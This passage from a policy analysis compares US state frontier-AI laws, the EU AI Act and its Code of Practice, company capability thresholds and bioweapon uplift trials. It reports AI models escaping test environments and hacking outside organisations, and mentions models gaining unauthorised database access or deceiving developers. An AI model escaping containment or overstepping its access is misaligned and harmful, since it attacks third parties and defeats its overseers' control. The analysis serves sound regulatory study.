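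Such an audit is still useful because a developer can't easily hide a missing test from someone with access to its records. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. California had planned to wait until 2030 to start audits so that the auditing industry had time to grow, but it later dropped them.

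Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, so that outsiders can compare developers' claims more easily. It would accept compliance with a suitable federal law in place of its own requirements, but only if that law also required independent audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Same | Same |
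| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The first year of SB 53

California will not start publishing summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports until January 1, 2027, and the summaries will not name the companies. Most of the evidence on the law's first year therefore comes from outside the state government.

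A complaint against OpenAI shows how enforcement of SB 53 might work. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* on a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of loss of control. If the accusation is right, OpenAI violated the law by breaking its own commitment, and a company that had never promised those assessments could have released the same models without violating SB 53 in this way.

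Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, noted in 2025 that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. An Illinois-style audit would routinely check for missing assessments.

The fullest study so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published in November by a team under Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. It views SB 53's design more favourably, arguing that legislators know too little to write detailed rules but that waiting could lead to severe harm. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own safety practices and making them disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check and use to write better rules. The study disagrees with Americans for Responsible Innovation partly about how much checking the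 law allows. California can receive reports and sue, but SB 53 gives officials no routine power to inspect a company or test its models.

Risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, according to the Carnegie team. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A law meant to gather evidence should cover such events, but developers would not have to report many of them. If a model breaks into a database without hurting anyone, the break-in counts as a critical safety incident only if the model also deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The Carnegie team wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to improve model testing.

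*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace is a good reason not to write a particular biology test into a statute, since the test could be obsolete within a year. It is a weaker reason to let each company choose its own threshold, because a legislature could instead give an agency the power to set thresholds and revise them as tests improve.

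The July draft of California's SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The final law only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes in its yearly reviews, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The department must consider any similar thresholds in federal law or international standards, and must align its recommendations with a federal definition where this fits the law's purposes.

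These reviews cover the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". The department could recommend replacing the 10^26 threshold with a test of capabilities, but SB 53 does not require any agency to review whether 50 is the right number of people or whether separate attacks should count together. New York's new office must report any changes it recommends to the act from January 2028, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency must do the same from January 2029. Neither is limited to particular definitions, so both could address these questions.

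## The EU AI Act: systemic risk without a casualty figure

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets no casualty figure. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of an online edition of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread widely through the products that companies build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or its foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of probability and severity,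 much as Koessler and colleagues do, but gives no number for either.

The Act comes closest to specifying a scale of harm in Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages that help courts interpret it. *Recital 110*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". It also lists CBRN weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation among the risks.

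### From 10^25 operations to a classification

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is a relative test, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. A model that can guide a student through making a virus might therefore fall outside the definition once more advanced models exist, even though it would help the student just as much.

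*Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure. GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) and the largest Llama 3.1 model (3.8 × 10^25) are between the EU and US thresholds.

The EU's compute count is also broader than California's. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, it includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text that a company produces with another model. For example, a company might train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, partly on a trillion tokens generated by its own larger model of 1 trillion parameters. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, generating the text would take 2 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Some distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's output, therefore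 cross the threshold even though their own training compute falls below it.

Article 52 of the AI Act gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. A company that has planned a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations therefore can't wait until training ends to give notice.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The film studio in the earlier example, whose video model has no chemistry capability, could argue this. But the developer has the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays classified as a systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, explains that under the Commission's guidelines the argument must be based on the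 model's capabilities. SB 53 has no such procedure, so a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations is a frontier model in California even if it is harmless.

A model with high-impact capabilities has systemic risk under Article 51 even if its training took far fewer than the 10^25 operations above which the Act presumes such capabilities. In practice, someone else has to identify a model below the threshold, because its developer has little reason to report it.

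### The Annex XIII criteria

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that either the model's capabilities or its impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, taking into account seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full.

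| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Capability, by proxy |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Capability, by proxy |
| (c) Training compute, or estimated cost, time or energy | Capability, by proxy |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Kind of capability |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | Capability, more directly |
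| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Reach |

The annex does not weight its criteria, and only criterion (f) includes a numerical threshold. The European Commission has indicated in its published answers on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

Reach is a sensible measure of only some dangers. If a chatbot changes the vote of one user in 1,000, it changes one vote with 1,000 users and 50,000 votes with 50 million. But a terrorist who wants help with a nerve agent needs only one account. Criteria (f) and (g) could also miss a downloadable model with a very large audience, because anyone can run it without registering.

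Unlike SB 53, the EU AI Act can cover dangerous small models through designation, but this power has limits. Training the genome model Evo 2 took about a fifth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Criterion (d) mentions biological sequences, yet the Act's rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, which must competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only handles DNA probably doesn't qualify. The four-person company's virology chatbot might count as general-purpose, but it has few users and doesn't match the leading models overall. The Commission would have to argue that equivalent capability in one dangerous field is enough.

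A developer with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

### The Code of Practice

Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act describes these duties only in general terms. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), a voluntary document drafted by experts the Commission appointed, gives the details. Companies that don't sign the Code must find another way to show that they comply with the Act. For those that do sign, following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

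The Code names four risks that a signatory must always consider: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble the harms listed in SB 53. SB 53 has no counterpart to harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society.

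For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. That goes further than the US state laws, which describe likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". But the Code accepts estimates in words, such as a score of "moderate" or a pair like "unlikely" and "high impact", as well as percentages and sums in euros.

The signatory then compares the result with risk tiers it has defined itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, but can also include risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the signatory must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require.

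A score just below a tier isn't enough to justify releasing a model. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for errors in testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail. Suppose a company's biology tier begins at 50% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and a new model scores 46%. If the company knows that better prompting has raised earlier models' scores by up to 10 points, it should treat the new model as having reached the tier.

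If the risks aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead with developing, releasing or using it. The signatory may also have to withdraw a model that is already on sale. This rule resembles SB 1047's release ban more closely than anything in the current laws of California, New York or Illinois does.

Companies still decide what level of risk is "acceptable", but CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that they have to fix it in advance, so they can't relax it when a release is near. This protection is limited because a signatory can revise its framework if it records and explains the change, and the deadline for confirming the framework is two weeks before release. By then a company probably knows how its model performed.

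The AI Office receives the unredacted framework and a report that justifies the decision to proceed, explains when that justification would stop being valid, and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, the AI Office can also object that the framework was too lenient, because the underlying duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the Act.

### Is it better to name no number?

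The table shows how the Act differs from SB 53 in particular cases. It assumes the models are large enough for both laws to cover them.

| Harm | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty unconnected groups use a model's help to carry out chemical attacks that kill ten people each | Below the threshold | Covered as a CBRN risk |
| A hacker directs a model through a cyberattack that kills 120 people | Outside the listed ways | Covered as cyber offence |
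| A chatbot campaign misleads millions of voters and injures nobody | Outside the listed ways | Covered as harmful manipulation |
| A model's hiring advice discriminates against 2 million applicants | Outside the listed ways | Unclear, because weaker models can discriminate too |

Supporters of the EU's approach can point to the third row. A rigged election has no death toll, and any conversion of lost votes into deaths or dollars would be arbitrary. They can also argue that a precise threshold treats nearly identical risks differently without reflecting any real knowledge. Nobody can predict whether a chemical attack would injure 49 people or 51, and the California legislature cut its figure from 100 to 50 without recording a reason. Without a casualty threshold, a regulator can also act on the same warning signs whether the likely toll is 30 or 3,000.

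The first argument for a numerical threshold is legal certainty. One company might call a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a deadly attack "moderate", while another might call it "critical" and hold its model back. Both could defend their choice under the Code, but neither can know beforehand whether the AI Office will agree. The uncertainty is more serious than it would be in California, where SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

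Wide discretion can also expose the regulator to pressure. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. If the Commission later decided that an American model's risks were acceptable after all, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had acted on the evidence or because of a tariff threat. A published limit would make such a reversal more visible.

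A broad definition could also spread attention too thinly. An AI Office with a small staff could spend its time on biased or misleading answers and fail to examine a model that helps people cause pandemics. The Code's list of four mandatory risks reduces this danger, though the list includes harmful manipulation.

However, a casualty figure would provide less certainty than its supporters suggest. SB 53 has one, but the companies it covers still choose their own capability thresholds and have to guess what "material" means. Neither California's system nor the EU's specifies how likely a disaster has to be before a company must hold a model back. Adding "more than 50 people" to the EU's definition would not change that, and it would exclude harms that EU legislators deliberately included.

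It would be better to use numbers only where they fit. After bringing together experts from government, industry and universities to discuss common risk tiers, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favoured quantitative tiers because they clarify how a dangerous capability relates to expected harm. It recommended systematic qualitative analysis where numbers fail. The AI Office could, for example, publish a maximum acceptable increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack and leave manipulation to judgement. The estimates would be as uncertain as those for any other AI risk limit, but companies would at least be working to the same limit.

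### The compute figure in 2026

The Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the Act, still has the original figure.

A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had suggested a new threshold, possibly based on something other than compute, and a quick way for developers to contest the presumption. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explained that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They also wanted the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

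Raising the figure to 10^26 would match US law and exempt many ordinary models from the presumption. But going by Kaplan's disclosure, most Claude models released in 2026 would then be below the threshold. They could still qualify as systemic-risk models under Article 51 because of their capabilities, but the Commission would lose the presumption that now applies to any of them above 10^25.

### The first enforcement cases

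The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web said that refusing a request for information, or giving misleading answers, can by itself lead to a fine. Further rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how developers must give officials access to a model and how the Commission runs cases that may end in a fine.

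The first possible cases involve no deaths. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By July 31 the Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

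Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, didn't name the companies but said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

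*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. Officially, the Commission has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies. It also wants to know whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU, which matters because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market.

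Both companies could argue that the Act doesn't apply to an escaped model they had not yet released. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, notes that Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(8) goes further and excludes pre-release research, testing and development from the whole Act.

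MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how the exception for testing in real-world conditions applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The wording of Article 3 seems to favour the companies. It defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and an unplanned escape doesn't fit that description well.

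The Commission could also argue that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a reading that people familiar with the matter described to Bloomberg. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Article 52 also applies before release, since a developer may have to notify the Commission while a model is still in training. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, which commits them to managing risks throughout development. But the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act, so the Code is useful mainly as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

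That argument is strongest if the escaped models later went on sale in the EU, because the Commission could then ask whether the developer's risk assessment had dealt with the escape. It is much weaker for a model that a company only uses internally. SB 53 covers the danger from unreleased frontier models more clearly because its definition of catastrophic risk includes development and internal use, but it covers only harm above its threshold.

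## Company capability thresholds and how they are tested

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish their own capability thresholds and can penalise them for not following what they published. The EU's Code of Practice has similar requirements for its signatories. The detailed descriptions of dangerous abilities are therefore in documents that companies began writing before these laws existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first such policy to September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, nine of which included capability thresholds.

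An attorney general enforcing SB 53 would probably start with a company's compliance documents rather than its better-known main safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also separate from its main safety policy. It covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" that arise when OpenAI builds, stores, releases or uses its most advanced models, which closely follows SB 53's wording. The main policies still shape how both companies test and release their models.

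### Three companies' thresholds for weapons

The table compares the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), Anthropic's policy (version 3.4, July 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, as METR quotes it).

| Threshold | Level of harm | Ability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Helps novices create known threats | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
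| OpenAI, "Critical" | Same | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job itself with connected equipment | Safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "Catastrophic damages", with no figure | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon | Filters on conversations, access controls, attempts to break the safeguards, and security against theft |
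| Anthropic, new weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Replaces rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | At least the same protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | "Severe scale", with no figure | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm | Safeguards against misuse and theft |

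Google DeepMind's wording is the only one of the three to mention expected harm. Like the US launch rules, it combines how likely an attack is with how many people it would hurt. But it doesn't quantify "severe", so an outsider can't do the calculation.

All three companies compare their models with a world that had weaker AI or none. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and Anthropic measures help with new weapons against the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline avoids a problem that Koessler and colleagues described, in which each developer compares its models with those of other developers. If every new model were 1.3 times as helpful as the last, no single release would look alarming, but after six releases attackers would have almost five times as much help (1.3^6 ≈ 4.8).

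Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The change matters less for biological weapons than for some other dangers. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic still commits to its existing chemical and biological protections regardless of what competitors do.

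Companies also decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about risk. They need approval from the board and a separate trust if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being just as dangerous. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if a model can automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version of its risk report.

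### Between 50 victims and thousands

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's level of severe harm is at least 40 times the states' figure of 50. Its financial level, hundreds of billions of dollars, is at least 200 times the states' $1 billion. The Tokyo sarin attack, which killed or severely injured about 60 people, would exceed the states' threshold but reach only 3% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's point of comparison, COVID-19, is higher still, with about 7 million recorded deaths.

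A model could fall between SB 53's level and OpenAI's by helping with a weapon that can't kill thousands. For example, it might give expert-level help with a device that spreads radioactive material and could kill or seriously injure 80 people. This could be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which covers radiological weapons. The harm would be far below OpenAI's level, and METR's summary of the dangers OpenAI tracks includes biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not radiological weapons. A cyberattack that a model carries out alone and that kills 200 hospital patients would also fall between the two levels.

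The gap is smaller for chemical and biological weapons than it appears from the numbers, because OpenAI's "High" threshold for these is defined by a model's abilities and sets no minimum death toll. A model that helps a novice make a known nerve agent would arguably reach it even if the likely attack would kill only 60 people. OpenAI uses the figure of thousands mainly to choose which dangers to track and what level of ability to worry about. It says that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get enough attention.

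SB 53 requires a company's published framework to cover catastrophic risk as the law defines it, even if the company's main policy sets a higher harm level. Such a company therefore needs a second set of thresholds for the state, or at least a document explaining how the first set covers smaller attacks.

### Question sets and expert judgement

An engineer can't tell from a phrase such as "significantly help" whether a model has crossed the threshold. Companies use several kinds of test to find out, and the cheapest is a set of questions with known answers.

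Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes how the company tested the model, shows how much results can differ between question sets. Opus 4 was past the threshold on a test of practical virology knowledge but well short of it on a test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Human experts averaged 22.1% on the virology test, and Anthropic treated that score as the threshold. An earlier Claude model had already passed it, so the test could no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones. On the biological weapons test, Anthropic would have been concerned if the model had matched or beaten experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than its predecessor, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

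Companies also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists question a model at length. Biosecurity staff from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days with Opus 4 and wrote a report. This test had no numerical threshold. The staff thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also found that it made critical errors that would have prevented many attackers from succeeding.

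This kind of judgement matters even more for the threshold on new weapons, because few people have the relevant expertise. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, had not reached this threshold. In a review on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR found that this conclusion rested mostly on weaknesses the model showed in red-teaming, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of expert-level ideas. An outsider repeating the assessment would have to find equally qualified experts, who might form a different opinion.

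Neither method measures what a person could achieve with the model's help. A chatbot might answer every question correctly and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

### What uplift trials have found

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Such trials are expensive and still uncommon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers and found that only Anthropic had reported one.

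Anthropic's trial for Opus 4 tested written planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested practical work in a laboratory run by the research organisation Active Site. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested work on biology problems that people can solve on a computer.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Main result | Uplift |
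|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | A written plan, up to two days | Average score of 63% ± 13% with Opus 4, 25% ± 13% without | 2.53 times |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% completed the main tasks with models, 6.6% without | 0.79 times (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer tasks, up to 13 hours each | Higher accuracy with models | 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

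Anthropic removed the model's safeguards for its trial, and Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's own analysis had suggested that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It released the model that month with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had an uplift of 1.70 times and was released without them.

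The uplift of 2.53 is very uncertain because the groups were small. If the ± figures are margins of error, the true averages could be as close as 50% and 38%, an uplift of 1.3, or as far apart as 76% and 12%, an uplift of 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range between them includes both of Anthropic's limits. The result also could not have reached the upper limit, because with a control group average of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4.

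The trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger. Participants had little or no laboratory experience and attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a harmless one. Researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI models and assessed their work without knowing who had used one. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence, as did five of the 76 without them.

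The models may still have helped. Their users did better on four of the five individual tasks, and usually got further before giving up or running out of time. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

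Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group to finish, but only 6.6% did, which left the trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. A trial that large would be slow and expensive. Two new models came out while Hong and colleagues were running their eight-week trial, and they published the results six months later.

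Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison with experts, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could. The trial had its own weaknesses, since participants knew which group they were in and a few found some of the questions online.

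The two trials' results probably differ because the tasks did. A model can give an answer to someone at a computer, but it can't supply manual skill or detect that a sample looks wrong unless the person shows it. In the laboratory trial, two fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials since 2023 and shows the same split. The large increases came from planning and computer tasks, while laboratory trials with 8, 10 and 153 people found no significant effect on their main results.

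Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology could benefit more, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to people with undergraduate science degrees, who are closer to that group than many of the novices were.

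### From a trial result to a "material contribution"

Question sets and the study by Zhang and colleagues are evidence about whether a model's help with a weapon is "expert-level", one part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Laboratory trials are better evidence about another part, "materially contribute", because they measure whether help with a task leads to success. None of these tests measures the number of victims, which depends on the weapon and how an attacker uses it.

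The earlier example of a rare attack shows how much the uncertainty matters. It assumed one attempt every 100 years with a 1% chance of success, or a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. If the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial applied to the whole attack, the chance of success would rise to 1.42% and the yearly risk to 1.42 in 10,000, within HSE's limit of 2 in 10,000. At the top of the estimate's interval, the yearly risk would be 2.62 in 10,000, over the limit. At the bottom, the model would make the attack less likely.

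A developer could cite the main result as evidence that its model makes no material contribution. The attorney general could reply that the trial didn't rule out a doubling, and that it left out obstacles such as obtaining materials, which a model might help with. Neither side could prove its case from the trial alone.

The results of Anthropic's planning trial are even harder to translate into a chance of success, because a plan that scores 63% doesn't have a 63% chance of working. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. If an attacker couldn't correct the failure, the chance of success would be zero with or without the model, and a score 2.53 times as high wouldn't change that. But an attacker who could correct it with a few more weeks of work might get most of what he needed from the better plan.

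The choice of control group also has legal consequences. Because SB 53 has an exception for public information, a group with ordinary internet access is a fair stand-in for the legal baseline. Reflection, an AI company, made a different comparison in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), testing whether its Beam model gave novices more help with planning than Kimi K3, a competitor's model. This comparison is useful for deciding whether one more release makes the world more dangerous, but under SB 53, a finding that both models help equally wouldn't excuse either. The trial was also small, had no laboratory stage and didn't reach statistical significance, yet Reflection used it as one input when assessing the risk of releasing Beam.

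After an attack, the average effect measured in uplift trials would matter less, because a court could read the attacker's conversations and see whether the model had solved a problem that was blocking the attack. A model that helps one person in a thousand might show no measurable effect in a trial of 153 people and still have contributed decisively to that person's attack. The trials would be more relevant to whether the developer could have foreseen the attack. This gives a company worried about liability a reason not to run them, and SB 53 doesn't require uplift trials unless the company's own framework does.

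### No agreed measurements

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticizes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Khan argues that even CBRN capability lacks agreed methods of evaluation, that the proposal relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it, and that its annual audits would test a company against the company's own framework. Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI had already questioned, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, whether developers' tests show that amateurs could build biological weapons. They were responding to Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.

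Without a common method, two companies can get the same result and act differently. Anthropic set its uplift limits of 2.8 and 5 using its own analysis. A competitor that required an uplift of 5 before adding safeguards could have released a model identical to Opus 4 without safeguards, and both companies could have fully followed their own frameworks.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026, three months after rewriting the whole policy, and said the revision was meant to track the relevant danger more closely (Anthropic, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and ignores other ways it could help. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released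 a similar one, which makes OpenAI's threshold depend partly on its least cautious competitor.

Published safeguards do not always work as described. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that for eleven months its biological weapons filters had not covered traffic from its human feedback contractors.

### Acting when a threshold can't be ruled out

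When measurements are uncertain, Anthropic adds safeguards before it has proof. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company activated ASL-3 as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Anthropic accepts that written trials are imperfect proxies for real attacks, and reports that its eight-person laboratory pilot in 2024 found no uplift.

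This approach puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to release a model without extra protection, so a noisy trial counts in favour of safeguards. Under a rule that required proof of danger, a company could avoid safeguards by running small trials that rarely detect an effect. The laboratory trial's main result, for example, would not trigger a rule that required a statistically significant effect, but a company that had to rule out a doubling would still need safeguards, because the interval extends to 2.62.

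Precaution makes most sense when safeguards cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. Suppose filters cost $50 million a year, including the inconvenience to legitimate biologists, and would prevent $1 billion in expected harm if the model were dangerous. The filters are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. If withholding the model would prevent the same harm but cost $800 million, that chance would have to exceed 80%. The evidence on Opus 4 could easily be strong enough to justify the filters but far too weak to justify withholding the model.

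The rule is also less useful once models are so capable that companies can't rule out that they have crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule this out for its threshold on automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This approach is practical when the only duty is to write a report, but if companies had to withhold every model they couldn't prove safe, it could block the release of every leading model.

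## The FRONTIER Act: graded duties and an emergency power

State laws mostly let developers decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would limit that discretion. Licensed outsiders would judge whether the biggest developers' safeguards are good enough, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order blocking a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

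Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a much broader discussion draft they had released in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

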